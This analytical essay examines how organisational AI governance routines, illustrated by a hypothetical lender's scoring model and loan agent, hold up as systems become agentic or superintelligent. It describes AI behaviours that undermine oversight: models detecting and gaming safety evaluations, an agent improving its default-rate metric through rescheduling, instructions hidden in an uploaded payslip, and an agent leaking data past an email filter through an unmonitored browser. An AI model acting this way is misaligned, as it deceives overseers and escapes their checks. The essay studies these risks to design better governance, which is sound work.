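# Extending Organisational AI Governance from Narrow AI to AGI and Superintelligence

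## What organisational AI governance is, and what more autonomous systems change

Organisational AI governance is the set of rules, roles, processes and tools by which an organisation keeps its use or development of AI in line with the law, its own aims and ethical norms. A bank that uses a statistical model to help make lending decisions and a company that trains such models for sale both need some form of it. Most of the daily work consists of governance routines, the procedures that staff repeat. Staff keep a list of the AI systems in use, make someone responsible for each, approve new uses, report problems to a person with the authority to stop the system, and consult the people it affects.

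Organisations developed these routines for narrow AI, meaning systems built for one bounded task, whose output a competent person can check. Many of the systems they now buy plan and carry out long chains of steps with little instruction, and some developers hope to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything. Either change could break a routine, though in different ways, so organisations have to assess each routine separately. Even people who think organisations should start building governance capacity (the skills, staff, information, authority and habits that governance needs) whatever comes later will want some idea of which routines would still work.

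### A definition, and where it places AI

In *Defining organizational AI governance*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) found few earlier definitions of AI governance, and several of those concerned the rules that societies make for AI. The definition closest to a single firm's needs, from Schneider and colleagues, tied AI governance to a business's strategy and objectives and largely omitted law and ethics. Mäntymäki and colleagues include both, defining AI governance as a system of "rules, practices, processes, and technological tools" that keeps an organisation's use of AI aligned with its strategies, objectives and values, with legal requirements, and with the principles of ethical AI that the organisation follows. "Use" covers everything from the first sketch of a use case to the disposal of the system.

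The ethical part of this definition is weaker than it looks, because an organisation largely chooses the principles it follows. One with undemanding principles can meet that part easily, so stricter requirements have to come from the law and outside pressure.

Mäntymäki and colleagues define AI governance as a part of corporate governance and of IT governance, overlapping with data governance. This is sensible because a firm that builds on its existing governance avoids running the same process twice. But it assumes that an AI system is an IT system with some special features. IT governance is largely about decision rights, meaning who in the organisation may decide what. People make all of these decisions for a database, whereas an AI system that holds permissions, sends letters and moves money makes some of them itself. It is unclear whether the IT department's procedures were meant for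 such a system. The same paper leaves the idea of AI systems doing the governing to future research.

### The hourglass, with a lender inside it

A hypothetical consumer lender uses a model to score 2,000 loan applications a day. The model gives a numerical estimate of the default risk for each application, and loan officers consider that estimate when deciding whether to lend. This is an ordinary use of narrow AI.

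In *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) describe governance as an hourglass, in which outside requirements pass down through the organisation into work on each system. They tested the model with a large Finnish financial company, a setting similar to a lender's.

The top of the hourglass is the environment. It consists of binding law, principles and guidelines that organisations adopt voluntarily, and pressure from stakeholders. These are listed roughly from most to least binding. For the lender, they might be credit and discrimination law, an industry code, and pressure from investors. The narrow middle is the organisation. Its managers decide what to use AI for and whether they have the staff and training for it (strategic alignment). They also decide which values apply and how much risk they will tolerate (value alignment). For instance, the lender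 has to decide how large a gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants it will accept before it withdraws a model.

The bottom layer is the work on each system, and it has eight components:

- the AI system itself
- its algorithms
- data operations
- risk and impacts
- transparency, explainability and contestability
- accountability and ownership
- development and operations
- compliance

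Under these are numbered tasks that cover the system's life cycle. Staff enter the scoring model in a repository and give it an identifier, define its use case and operating environment, verify and validate it, approve its algorithm, control its versions and keep monitoring its performance. They also have to report back to managers, who otherwise have no overview of the systems they are running.

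This is a serviceable map of the work, but weaker evidence that the work prevents harm. The paper describes a trial with one company and a check against the European Union's AI Act while the Act was still a proposal. It does not compare firms that use the model with firms that do not. The order of the tasks also assumes that the use case comes first and that the system staff validate is the system that runs. Both assumptions hold for the scoring model, and its output can be checked reliably, though late, because borrowers eventually repay or default.

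### The NIST framework and the ISO standard

Many organisations start from one of two published documents. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in January 2023. It has four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles, training and culture, and includes the inventory of systems. *Map* covers establishing what a system is for, where it will run and whom it may affect. *Measure* covers testing and tracking the risks identified. *Manage* covers deciding which risks to treat first, acting on them, and having a way to disengage a system that departs from its intended use. Govern applies throughout the other three, and organisations return to all four over a system's life.

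In July 2024, NIST added a companion profile for generative AI to the framework. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft builds on the framework and leaves existing security frameworks in place. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no second edition of the framework, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the press may not report on a technical document.

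ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, follows the approach of older standards for quality and information security. It requires a management system in which managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities, staff assess risks and effects on people and put controls in place, internal auditors review the results, and the firm corrects problems and repeats the process. An outside body can then certify that the firm has such a system. A firm can therefore hold the certificate and still run a poor model, provided that it has a working procedure for detecting this.

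Both documents are general enough to apply to almost any AI system, including ones that nobody had in mind in 2023. This is convenient, but it also means that their continued applicability is little evidence that governance still works. For example, "assess the risk" remains good advice even when no one in an organisation is able to assess a system's risks. We should therefore look for failures in the specific routines an organisation uses to follow the advice.

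### Narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence and agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all of them. The press and politicians use these terms more loosely. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) applies "superintelligence" to any model that exceeds human-level intelligence, while BusinessToday's *'AI is like fake news'* reserves it for machines that surpass people in every domain. BusinessToday also classes today's systems as narrow AI, meaning single-task tools. That description fits the lender's scoring model but not the frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) that AP describes as solving complex, multistep problems on their own.

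An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions through tools over many steps with little instruction. The term refers to how a system works, not where it falls between narrow AI and superintelligence, so a system can be an agent without being very intelligent.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The White House argued in a fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, that the old name implies mere imitation or automation of human intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that for now the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the existing statute, and that the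 order places no obligations on private parties. The statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The lender's scoring model fits this definition, so it counts as Super Intelligence in the federal government's terminology.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed to ban superintelligence permanently. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he defines it as AI that exceeds the human brain's abilities in most functions or that could threaten humanity. The ban would presumably not cover narrow AI such as credit scoring.

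The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose wording for a federal definition. No report of that wording had come to light by 4 December, but it may exist, since Arnold & Porter reads the order as leaving open whether the proposal will be public. Only Congress could write the definition into the statute. On 28 November, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new name mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. Agencies are complying anyway. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft report on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems", meaning AI agents. Compliance officers can read "SI" in recent federal documents as "AI".

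### Autonomy and capability are different problems

Autonomy is how long a system acts alone before a person checks what it has done, while capability is how well it performs. A thermostat runs for years without supervision but can do almost nothing, whereas a model that answers one very hard chemistry question and then stops is capable but has hardly any autonomy.

Capability and autonomy tend to rise together. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a system cannot repair its mistakes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete the whole task correctly about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. A small gain in capability can therefore make a long unsupervised run tempting when it was previously a bad idea. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so these numbers are only an illustration.

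Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with an agent that takes 20,000 actions a day across applications, letters and payments. It asks an applicant for a missing payslip, corrects a record, offers a new repayment date or releases funds. A loan officer would understand any one of these actions, but checking them all at one minute each would take 333 hours a day, or the full working day of about 42 people. The actions also depend on one another. If the agent misreads a payslip at the third step, it may send a refusal letter at the ninth, and the letter will look reasonable to someone who sees nothing else.

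The lender's last system, which is hypothetical, is better at every task than any of the staff or any outside reviewer the lender could hire. Even if the lender slowed it down to ten decisions a day and gave reviewers a week for each, they would still struggle to assess its decisions, because the system is also better than they are at weighing the reasons for a loan. This difference in ability between a system and the people who oversee it is the capability gap. Adding reviewers would help with the 20,000 actions but would not do much to close this gap. Some checks would still work, since it is often easier to verify an answer than to find it, and the lender would still see whether borrowers repaid or defaulted. How much the gap matters will depend on what reviewers have to judge in a given routine.

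### How autonomous systems are now

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its January 2026 report *Time Horizon 1.1* put GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours. These figures measure capability, though people often read them as the time for which a model can be left alone. They are based on how long a person would take, and the model may need far less time. A 50% success rate would also be too low for a lender that sends out payments.

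Figures on AI's share of developers' own research come closer to measuring autonomy, but the developers supply them. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, published the same month. Agents that work through long tasks with nobody intervening are therefore less common than the headline figures suggest. The lender could realistically buy its agent in late 2026, but its third system does not exist.

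### Who can see what, and who can change it

Suppose the lender built its scoring model from its own records of past loans. It was then both the developer (the organisation that builds a model) and the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use), so all eight components of the hourglass were within one organisation. The lender is unlikely to build the agent and will probably buy one that runs on another company's model, which divides the information and the power to act between two firms.

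The developer knows what went into training, has the results of pre-release tests, and may notice a fault that appears across hundreds of customers. It can retrain the model, change its safeguards or withdraw it. But it does not see the lender's borrowers, or the complaint from one of them about a letter. The lender does, and it also decides which tools and accounts the agent may use, sets the spending limits, and can disconnect the agent from the payment system the same day. However, the lender cannot ordinarily inspect the training data or correct the model, and it may learn only afterwards that the developer has changed the version the agent runs on. A partial exception is a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are open to download, which the lender could retrain if it had the skills. Several of the hourglass model's tasks, such as verifying the algorithm and controlling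 its versions, therefore pass largely to a company over which the lender has no authority.

The developer's view is also incomplete. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing."

Most of the recent effort has gone into the developer's side. On the day of the renaming order, Trump and leaders of six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it says that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls on their models' capabilities and conduct, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from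 all of them. This arrangement would be familiar to a bank's auditors. It gives a customer such as the lender no direct view of the findings, but Arnold & Porter point out that commitments of this kind may become part of contracts and procurement terms that bind suppliers. The lender could ask for such terms, and for the outside auditor's findings, when it buys the agent.

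## How to test whether a governance routine still works

An organisation can test a governance routine in four steps. It states what the routine is for, lists the conditions the routine needs to work, asks which of those conditions will stop holding as systems become more autonomous or capable, and then chooses a verdict.

The routine's purpose should be a result, stated without mentioning the procedure. If a lender says that its quarterly model review exists to produce a quarterly report, the review will pass the test for any system. The review can fail if its stated purpose is to find out whether the model is still good enough to use.

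The test has three possible verdicts. A routine carries over if every assumption it depends on remains true. It carries over after redesign if an assumption fails, but the organisation can make that assumption true again or achieve the routine's purpose another way, using methods that already exist. The routine needs a new concept if its purpose depends on the failed assumption and nobody has demonstrated a substitute. Because the methods must already exist, a plan to rely on a future tool for reading a model's reasoning does not count as a redesign.

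Each verdict applies to a specific combination of routine, system and use, so a routine can still work for one system but fail for another.

### Seven assumptions to check

Most routines for narrow AI depend on some of these assumptions, though few depend on all of them:

- the governed system is stable
- a reviewer can judge its work
- it does not shape the evidence about itself
- people can act in time
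- an identifiable person has real authority over it
- sanctions change behaviour
- mistakes can be reversed

Approving a system before release makes sense only if it will behave roughly the same way afterwards. Designers of conventional automation can list in advance everything the software will do, so "certifying the artifact certifies the behavior", as *The CASE Framework* (2026), a paper on controls for business agents, puts it. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory and the other agents it works with. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how an agent's conduct can drift as its interactions accumulate. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) concludes that if an agent's compliance varies with the pressure around it, a single benchmark test is not enough where compliance is important. Organisations can partly restore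 stability by keeping to a fixed version and testing again after every change.

Reed and colleagues argue that to judge a system's work, a reviewer needs visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. Autonomy mainly reduces that capacity, because it gives the reviewer too much to read. When the system is more capable than the reviewer, the reviewer lacks the expertise to judge its work. Asking the system to explain itself helps less than one might hope, because a language model will readily produce a plausible account of its reasoning that need not match how it reached the decision.

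Evidence about a system should also come from a source other than the system itself. An agent that writes the case notes its reviewers read is like an employee who writes his own appraisal. Reed and colleagues warn that training which rewards an agent for reaching its goal may also teach it to get around monitoring. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Of the seven assumptions, this one deserves the most suspicion because the results look good when it fails. Staff will usually notice that they have run out of time to review cases, but they may never notice that the cases they review are misleading.

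To act in time, people must notice and intervene faster than harm builds up. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which applies the law and economics of human agents to AI, notes that ordinary monitoring may fail for agents that work at unprecedented speed and scale. Supervisors also learn less from past breaches than they used to. Reed and colleagues point out that supervisors study breaches to find patterns, but one breach by an AI agent is a poor guide to whether that agent or a similar one will repeat it.

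Real authority means being able to change what the system does. A manager named in a register lacks that authority if she can neither alter the model nor switch it off. According to Reed and colleagues, regulation generally assumes that the people it holds responsible both know the risks and can control them, but in an AI supply chain one company often has the knowledge while another has the control.

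Sanctions work on people because people care about their pay, their jobs and their reputations. *Governing AI Agents* suggests that financial rewards may not change how an AI agent pursues its goals, and says it is unclear how anyone could penalise one. An organisation can retrain or restrict an agent after a mistake, but this gives the agent no reason to be careful beforehand. Sanctions against the firm still work, but thorough monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against the firm, so, as Reed and colleagues observe, the firm may prefer not to know.

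The last assumption, that actions can be reversed, depends less on the system's intelligence than on its permissions. In *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports an example from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Reversibility is therefore often the easiest assumption to restore. For example, holding every payment for a day gives people a chance to cancel it, whatever the agent's reasons for making it.

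### Cognitive comparability

Several of these assumptions may have a common root. Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, developed this idea in two papers published in April 2026. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of governance assume "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Citizens who demand reasons must be able to follow them, and a parliament that questions an agency must be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Until now this parity has always existed, so theorists have had no reason to state the assumption.

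To find out what depends on the assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with public authority over one limited domain, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system's role, and must renew it periodically. Rost also makes the generous stipulation that the system tries to fulfil its mandate, so any failures come from the difference in ability and not from hostility.

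Rost then applies six conditions for acceptable authority:

- *legitimacy*: the people whom decisions bind can assess the reasons for them
- *accountability*: the authority has to answer for its conduct and can face consequences
- *corrigibility*: it accepts correction and shutdown
- *non-domination*: nobody holds an unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives
- *subsidiarity*: authority sits at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively
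- *institutional resilience*: one failure does not bring down the whole arrangement

The imagined system fails structurally on four of the six, meaning the failures persist however people build the arrangement. Rost thinks better design might solve two of them. Several systems that check one another could improve resilience, and independent reviewers could protect subsidiarity by enforcing the limits of the mandate. Legitimacy and non-domination need new theory, because existing theories don't explain what would count as a justification if no citizen could follow it, or how people could contest the decisions of something that outperforms them at everything.

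The system also fails on accountability and corrigibility, the two left out of the "four of six". Rost classes both failures as "contingent", meaning that better technology could in principle remove them, but qualifies both classifications. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators who can replace its leaders. Under a superintelligent authority, these checks would all weaken together, because each depends on overseers who can evaluate the system's performance. Rost concedes that "contingent" may understate this problem. The classification of corrigibility is contested because nobody has demonstrated a constraint that would hold a system clever enough to get around it.

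Rost's categories fit the three verdicts fairly well. A failure that design can solve calls for redesign, and one that needs new theory calls for a new concept. Contingent failures are harder to classify because they depend on a technique that no one has yet demonstrated. Until someone does, an organisation should treat a routine that relies on the technique as needing a new concept, and record which technique would change the verdict.

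One might object that the argument is circular. Rost takes the conditions from democratic and republican theory, which require that citizens can understand and contest what authorities do, and applies them to a system that by definition nobody can understand, so it is bound to fail. Rost replies that the conditions aren't designed to produce failure, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. That is true, but in all of those institutions both the authorities and the citizens are human, so the mixed results don't tell us much about this system.

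A bigger difficulty with applying the argument inside an organisation is that Rost's system governs people, whereas the lender's agent does not govern the lender. The lender can cancel the contract without any theory of legitimate authority. Its borrowers are closer to the position of Rost's citizens. The narrower point that still applies to the lender is that a check will fail if it requires someone to evaluate the system's reasons and nobody can.

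### Six arrangements, rated

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the six conditions to existing arrangements. These include US courts' use of statistical tools such as COMPAS, which estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending; the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices that use AI; the EU's AI Act; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models; and frontier developers' voluntary safety commitments. The sample also includes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because people often propose its nuclear inspections as a model for AI.

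"Strong" means that working mechanisms meet the condition, and "adequate" means that they meet it with minor gaps. "Strained" means that there are deficiencies only reform could fix, and "failing" means that no working mechanism exists. The rows are ordered from the smallest capability gap to the largest, except for the IAEA, which is only an analogy.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Non-domination | Accountability | Corrigibility | Resilience | Subsidiarity |
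|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| FDA, medical AI | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Strained | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| IAEA model | Adequate | Strained | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
| UK AISI | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
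| Voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained |

Excluding the IAEA, the rows have three, one, three, four and six strained or failing ratings. Rost reads this as a sign that strain tends to rise with the capability gap. Legitimacy and non-domination suffer most consistently, while corrigibility and resilience seem to depend more on how well the institution is designed. For example, a regulator can order a system off the market without understanding how it works.

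This is thin evidence, as Rost largely acknowledges. One person devised the framework and gave all 36 ratings. Rost marks three of them as borderline, including the EU's ratings for subsidiarity and resilience. Another analyst might rate either of these two as strained. If both changed, the EU's count would rise from three to five, above AISI's four, and only the voluntary commitments would still stand out. Rost accepts that, on the original ratings, the cases other than the voluntary commitments could not support even a hypothesis about capability.

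The weakest institutions in the sample govern the most capable systems. The voluntary commitments are weak because governments have not replaced them with anything stronger, which may have nothing to do with how capable the models are. The rating criteria make it even harder to separate the effects of capability from those of weak institutions. An arrangement can fail on legitimacy because it lacks democratic authorisation, as might an industry's voluntary code for a much simpler product. AISI fails on corrigibility because it cannot compel a developer to change or withhold a model, but legislators could give it that power by statute. Neither rating measures whether anyone can follow a model's reasoning.

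The FDA's row supports the same conclusion. The sentencing tool COMPAS predicts reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers, and a statistician could check it if the developer's trade secrets were disclosed. The FDA regulates more complex technology, yet it scores higher than the sentencing tools on four conditions and equals them on subsidiarity. It scores lower only on resilience, where Rost cites staff cuts of about 15% and weak monitoring after devices reach the market. The FDA can recall devices, publishes summaries of its decisions, and can agree in advance on how a device may change. Good governance design seems to make up for a good deal of complexity, at least at current levels of capability. An organisation whose governance of a narrow system is failing should therefore examine its own procedures before blaming the technology.

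Two of the paper's observations describe problems that are harder to blame on weak institutions and that more disclosure would not solve. Rost also considers these observations the most likely to survive replication. First, frontier models can detect safety evaluations and adjust their outputs. Their detection accuracy reached 80% in research Rost cites. Second, tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, whereas nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges.

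From this, Rost predicts that a very capable system that does not respond to oversight, such as a protein-folding program, should remain governable through disclosure, while a moderately capable system that responds strategically should not. The six cases don't test this prediction. If it is right, even when a system is no cleverer than its reviewers, organisations should ask whether it shapes the evidence about itself.

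### Experts whom their overseers cannot follow

People already govern experts whose work they don't understand. Few legislators could build a central bank's economic models, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued that all advanced knowledge depends on trusting people whose reasoning we cannot check. Overseers may therefore not need minds comparable to those they oversee.

Rost answers that the gap in these cases is limited, because legislators, with help from staff economists, can see whether inflation is near its target, judge the central bank's explanations, replace its leaders and revoke its mandate.

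Overseers can manage without following every step of an expert's reasoning, provided that they have an independent view of the results and a power of withdrawal that works in practice. This is a much weaker requirement than having minds comparable to the expert's, and many uses of AI will meet it. Some regulation already takes this approach. UK financial rules and data protection law require firms to achieve certain outcomes, and in theory the reasons for failure do not matter. Reed and colleagues find that in practice regulators soften these duties into something closer to due diligence, because even good governance can only reduce risk. Regulators then return to judging firms' procedures.

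Rost also argues that a large enough gap would make the results unreliable. The system could anticipate and influence the measures its overseers use, and they might be unable to work out what would have happened without it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested choosing between human experts by looking at how they fare in debate, whether other experts agree with them, how accurate they have been and whether they have conflicts of interest. Rost claims that these criteria cannot be applied to frontier AI, which has no community of peers and builds its track record largely in tests that it can learn to game.

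This claim seems too strong. A lender's system builds a track record on actual loans, and the lender can run a competitor's model on the same applications to see where the two disagree. But agreement between the models would be weaker evidence than agreement between two economists, because Reed and colleagues warn that agents trained on overlapping data and built on similar models may converge on the same strategies.

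### The lender's performance review

The hypothetical lender from the previous section reviews its scoring model every quarter. Analysts compare the defaults the model predicted with the repayments that followed. They do this to find out whether the model is still good enough to use, before a bad one does much harm to the lender or its applicants.

On 17 April 2026 US regulators revised their guidance to banks on reviews of this kind. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring, as well as checks on whether a model's design makes sense (conceptual soundness) and whether its predictions came true (outcomes analysis). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. The guidance is not enforceable, but it makes a good checklist for testing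 a governance routine.

Nearly everything the review depends on is true of the scoring model. The model stays the same until staff change it, a statistician can examine it, and the head of credit risk can withdraw it. Losses build up slowly enough for a quarterly review to limit them. Sanctions are irrelevant because the review does not rely on deterring the model.

Even here, one assumption is shaky, because the model affects the evidence used to review it. The lender sees repayments only from applicants it has approved. If it approves 1,200 of its 2,000 daily applicants, it learns nothing about how the other 800 would have repaid, so it can't see whether the model is rejecting reliable borrowers. The lender can deal with this by approving a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse and tracking their repayments. Credit scoring has always had this weakness, and the remedy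 fits inside the existing review, so the routine still works.

Now suppose the lender replaces the model with its agent, which takes 20,000 actions a day, or 1.8 million in a 90-day quarter. If one in a thousand is harmful, 1,800 harmful actions will have gone through before the review begins. The supplier may also have changed the underlying model during the quarter, in which case the analysts would be averaging the results of two different systems.

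The default rate becomes a poor measure because the agent can offer borrowers new repayment dates, and a loan with a new date is not in default. An agent instructed to keep defaults low could therefore produce an excellent default rate while the lender receives less money. This can happen whenever the agent's actions affect the number that reviewers use to judge it, even if the agent is neither deceitful nor unusually intelligent.

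The lender can fix all of this with existing methods. It can compare the cash it receives with the original repayment schedule, and take its records from the payment system instead of the agent's notes. It can repeat the review whenever the supplier changes the model, and set daily limits that stop the agent automatically. Reviewers can also read a random sample of whole applications. If they read 300 and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of applications contain one (0.99^300 is about 0.05). At 2,000 applications a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 20 applications with serious errors every day, so the lender needs the daily limits as well as the sample.

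US regulators have moved in a similar direction. They left generative and agentic AI out of the April guidance because they considered them too new and fast-changing. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) noted that bankers would have to sort out many of the resulting problems themselves. By October, regulators were asking banks how they limit, monitor, audit and shut down their agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

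On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, which guides its examiners on today's generative and agentic systems. According to Greenberg Traurig, examiners may consider how reversible an action is, how much autonomy the system has, and whether reviewers have the expertise, information, capacity and authority to stop it. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) adds that banks should consider keeping records good enough to reconstruct significant actions. The framework creates no new requirements and is too recent to have a track record. But it is recognisably a model review with faster monitoring and tighter limits, which supports the verdict that model review carries over after redesign.

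The lender's last system is better at judging loans than any reviewer it could hire. Outcomes analysis still provides some evidence, because borrowers still repay or default. Effective challenge and the review of conceptual soundness become much harder, because both need experts who can tell whether the system's reasons are good. If the system rejects an applicant for a reason nobody can assess, the lender cannot tell whether the refusal was sound or unfair.

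Slowing the system down gives reviewers more time for each decision, but it gives the lender less statistical evidence about the system as a whole. At ten decisions a day, the system makes 900 in a quarter. Even if it approved every applicant and 5% of borrowers normally defaulted, chance alone could easily produce anything from 32 to 58 defaults, so the analysts would detect only a large change in quality. The review needs a new concept for a system with full control over lending.

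The lender could instead change what it uses the system for. Rost suggests confining such systems to areas where people can assess the outcomes. If this one only estimated default risk for 2,000 applications a day, as the old scoring model did, most of the original review would work again, because the lender could check the estimates against repayments without knowing how the system produced them. The review could still miss a system that gave false estimates in a few carefully chosen cases.

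## Documentation: from model records to safety cases

To review a model, the lender has to know which model it is running and what that model is for. Organisations keep this information in an inventory, with one entry for each AI system. An entry for a narrow system usually gives the system's name, version, owner, purpose, training data, test results and known limits. Someone who did not build the system can then judge whether it suits a proposed use and find out whom to ask about it.

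Much of this format comes from model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Developers were releasing trained models with little information about where the models worked badly. A model card was to be a page or two long and cover the model's intended use, its data, its test results and any ethical concerns. It was also to report accuracy separately for different groups of people, since a good average can hide poor results for one group. The worked examples, a smile detector and a model that scores how toxic a comment is, each had one task and one kind of output.

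Frontier developers now publish system cards with most major releases. These can run past a hundred pages and cover both the model and the safeguards around it. They report tests for dangerous abilities and testers' attempts to make the model misbehave. But they describe the system the developer tested. The lender's agent has instructions, tools and accounts that the developer has never seen, so the lender still has to write its own record.

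Staff can keep some parts of the record for any system, however capable: an identifier, the date of each new version, and the reason they approved it. They need to know what they have installed, but not how it works. The written reason becomes more useful as systems change more often. If the lender recorded that it approved its scoring model because it predicted defaults better than the old one, a later reviewer can check whether it still does. The reviewer couldn't do this if the record gave only the risk committee's name and the date of approval.

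Logs of actions also carry over, provided they come from the systems the agent acts through. The legal magazine Solicitors Journal points out that an agent's log may record many events without establishing who authorised an action or why. The lender should take its log of payments from the payment system, as in the performance review, and its log of letters from the mail system. It should file the agent's explanations separately.

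### The model is only part of the system

The scoring model makes up nearly all of its system, whereas an agent consists of a model plus its instructions, memory, tools, credentials and any other agents it works with. As Solicitors Journal argues, changing any of the other parts can change the risk even if the model stays the same. An accurate inventory of models can therefore omit most of what determines an agent's risk.

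Suppose that in one year the supplier updates the agent's model four times, while the lender rewrites the agent's instructions every month and changes a tool every two months. If no two changes coincide, the agent runs in 23 different configurations that year, but a list of model versions would have only five entries. The count of 23 excludes changes to the agent's memory, which may change with every application.

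Firms need to record an AI agent's permissions as a set as well as individually. They normally divide a transaction between people, so that whoever requests a payment cannot also approve it. A quarterly check might confirm that each of an agent's permissions was properly authorised, but miss that together they let it request, approve and make the same payment.

The record should also distinguish actions that the agent's tools block from actions that its instructions only forbid. A language model interprets its instructions and may follow someone else's, such as those an applicant has hidden in an uploaded payslip.

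### More capability from the same model

An agent can also become more capable while its model stays the same. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls these improvements "non-model gains" and describes three main sources.

*Inference gain* comes from giving a model more computation to answer a question, for example by letting it reason for longer. One such technique made a small model, Qwen3-4B, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

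*Systems gain* comes from what developers build around the model, such as tools, elaborate instructions or a team of agents. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its type to find a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers.

*Asset gain* comes from something that neither the developer nor its testers had, such as classified data or special hardware. Goemans and colleagues admit that its size is very hard to estimate because few people have access to the assets. They cite earlier research in which specialised data gave the same improvement in performance as a thousandfold increase in training computation.

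The lender could produce modest versions of all three by doubling the agent's reasoning time, connecting it to another database, and giving it twenty years of private repayment records. The model's name and version would not change, but the old test results might no longer apply. Developers cannot test every combination of tools and data that a customer might try. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what someone could get a model to do with given resources and time, instead of looking for the model's limit. The lender can do something similar by recording the tools, data and reasoning time used in each test.

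Most of the people who wrote the paper work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in sharing responsibility with the firms that build on its models. But they take the main objection seriously: the underlying model still limits what the software around it can achieve, and many striking demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They also accept that most products built on frontier models do not extend what those models can do. This objection matters less to the lender than to a government worried about cyberattacks, because permission to release funds makes the mistakes of the lender's agent much more expensive even though it doesn't make the agent cleverer.

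### Written policy and actual capability

Even a record with all the right headings can fall behind the system it describes. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives a general explanation. One boundary surrounds everything a system can do, and the other everything its governance covers. Different teams set them at different times, so they rarely match. Some of the system's abilities end up outside any policy, and some policies, which McCann calls "theater", govern abilities the system doesn't have.

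In the paper's example, an agent can send emails, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its emails for sensitive information. The agent gets around the filter by putting the information into a web address and opening that address in its browser, which nobody monitors. The filter also searches emails for credit card numbers, which the agent has no access to.

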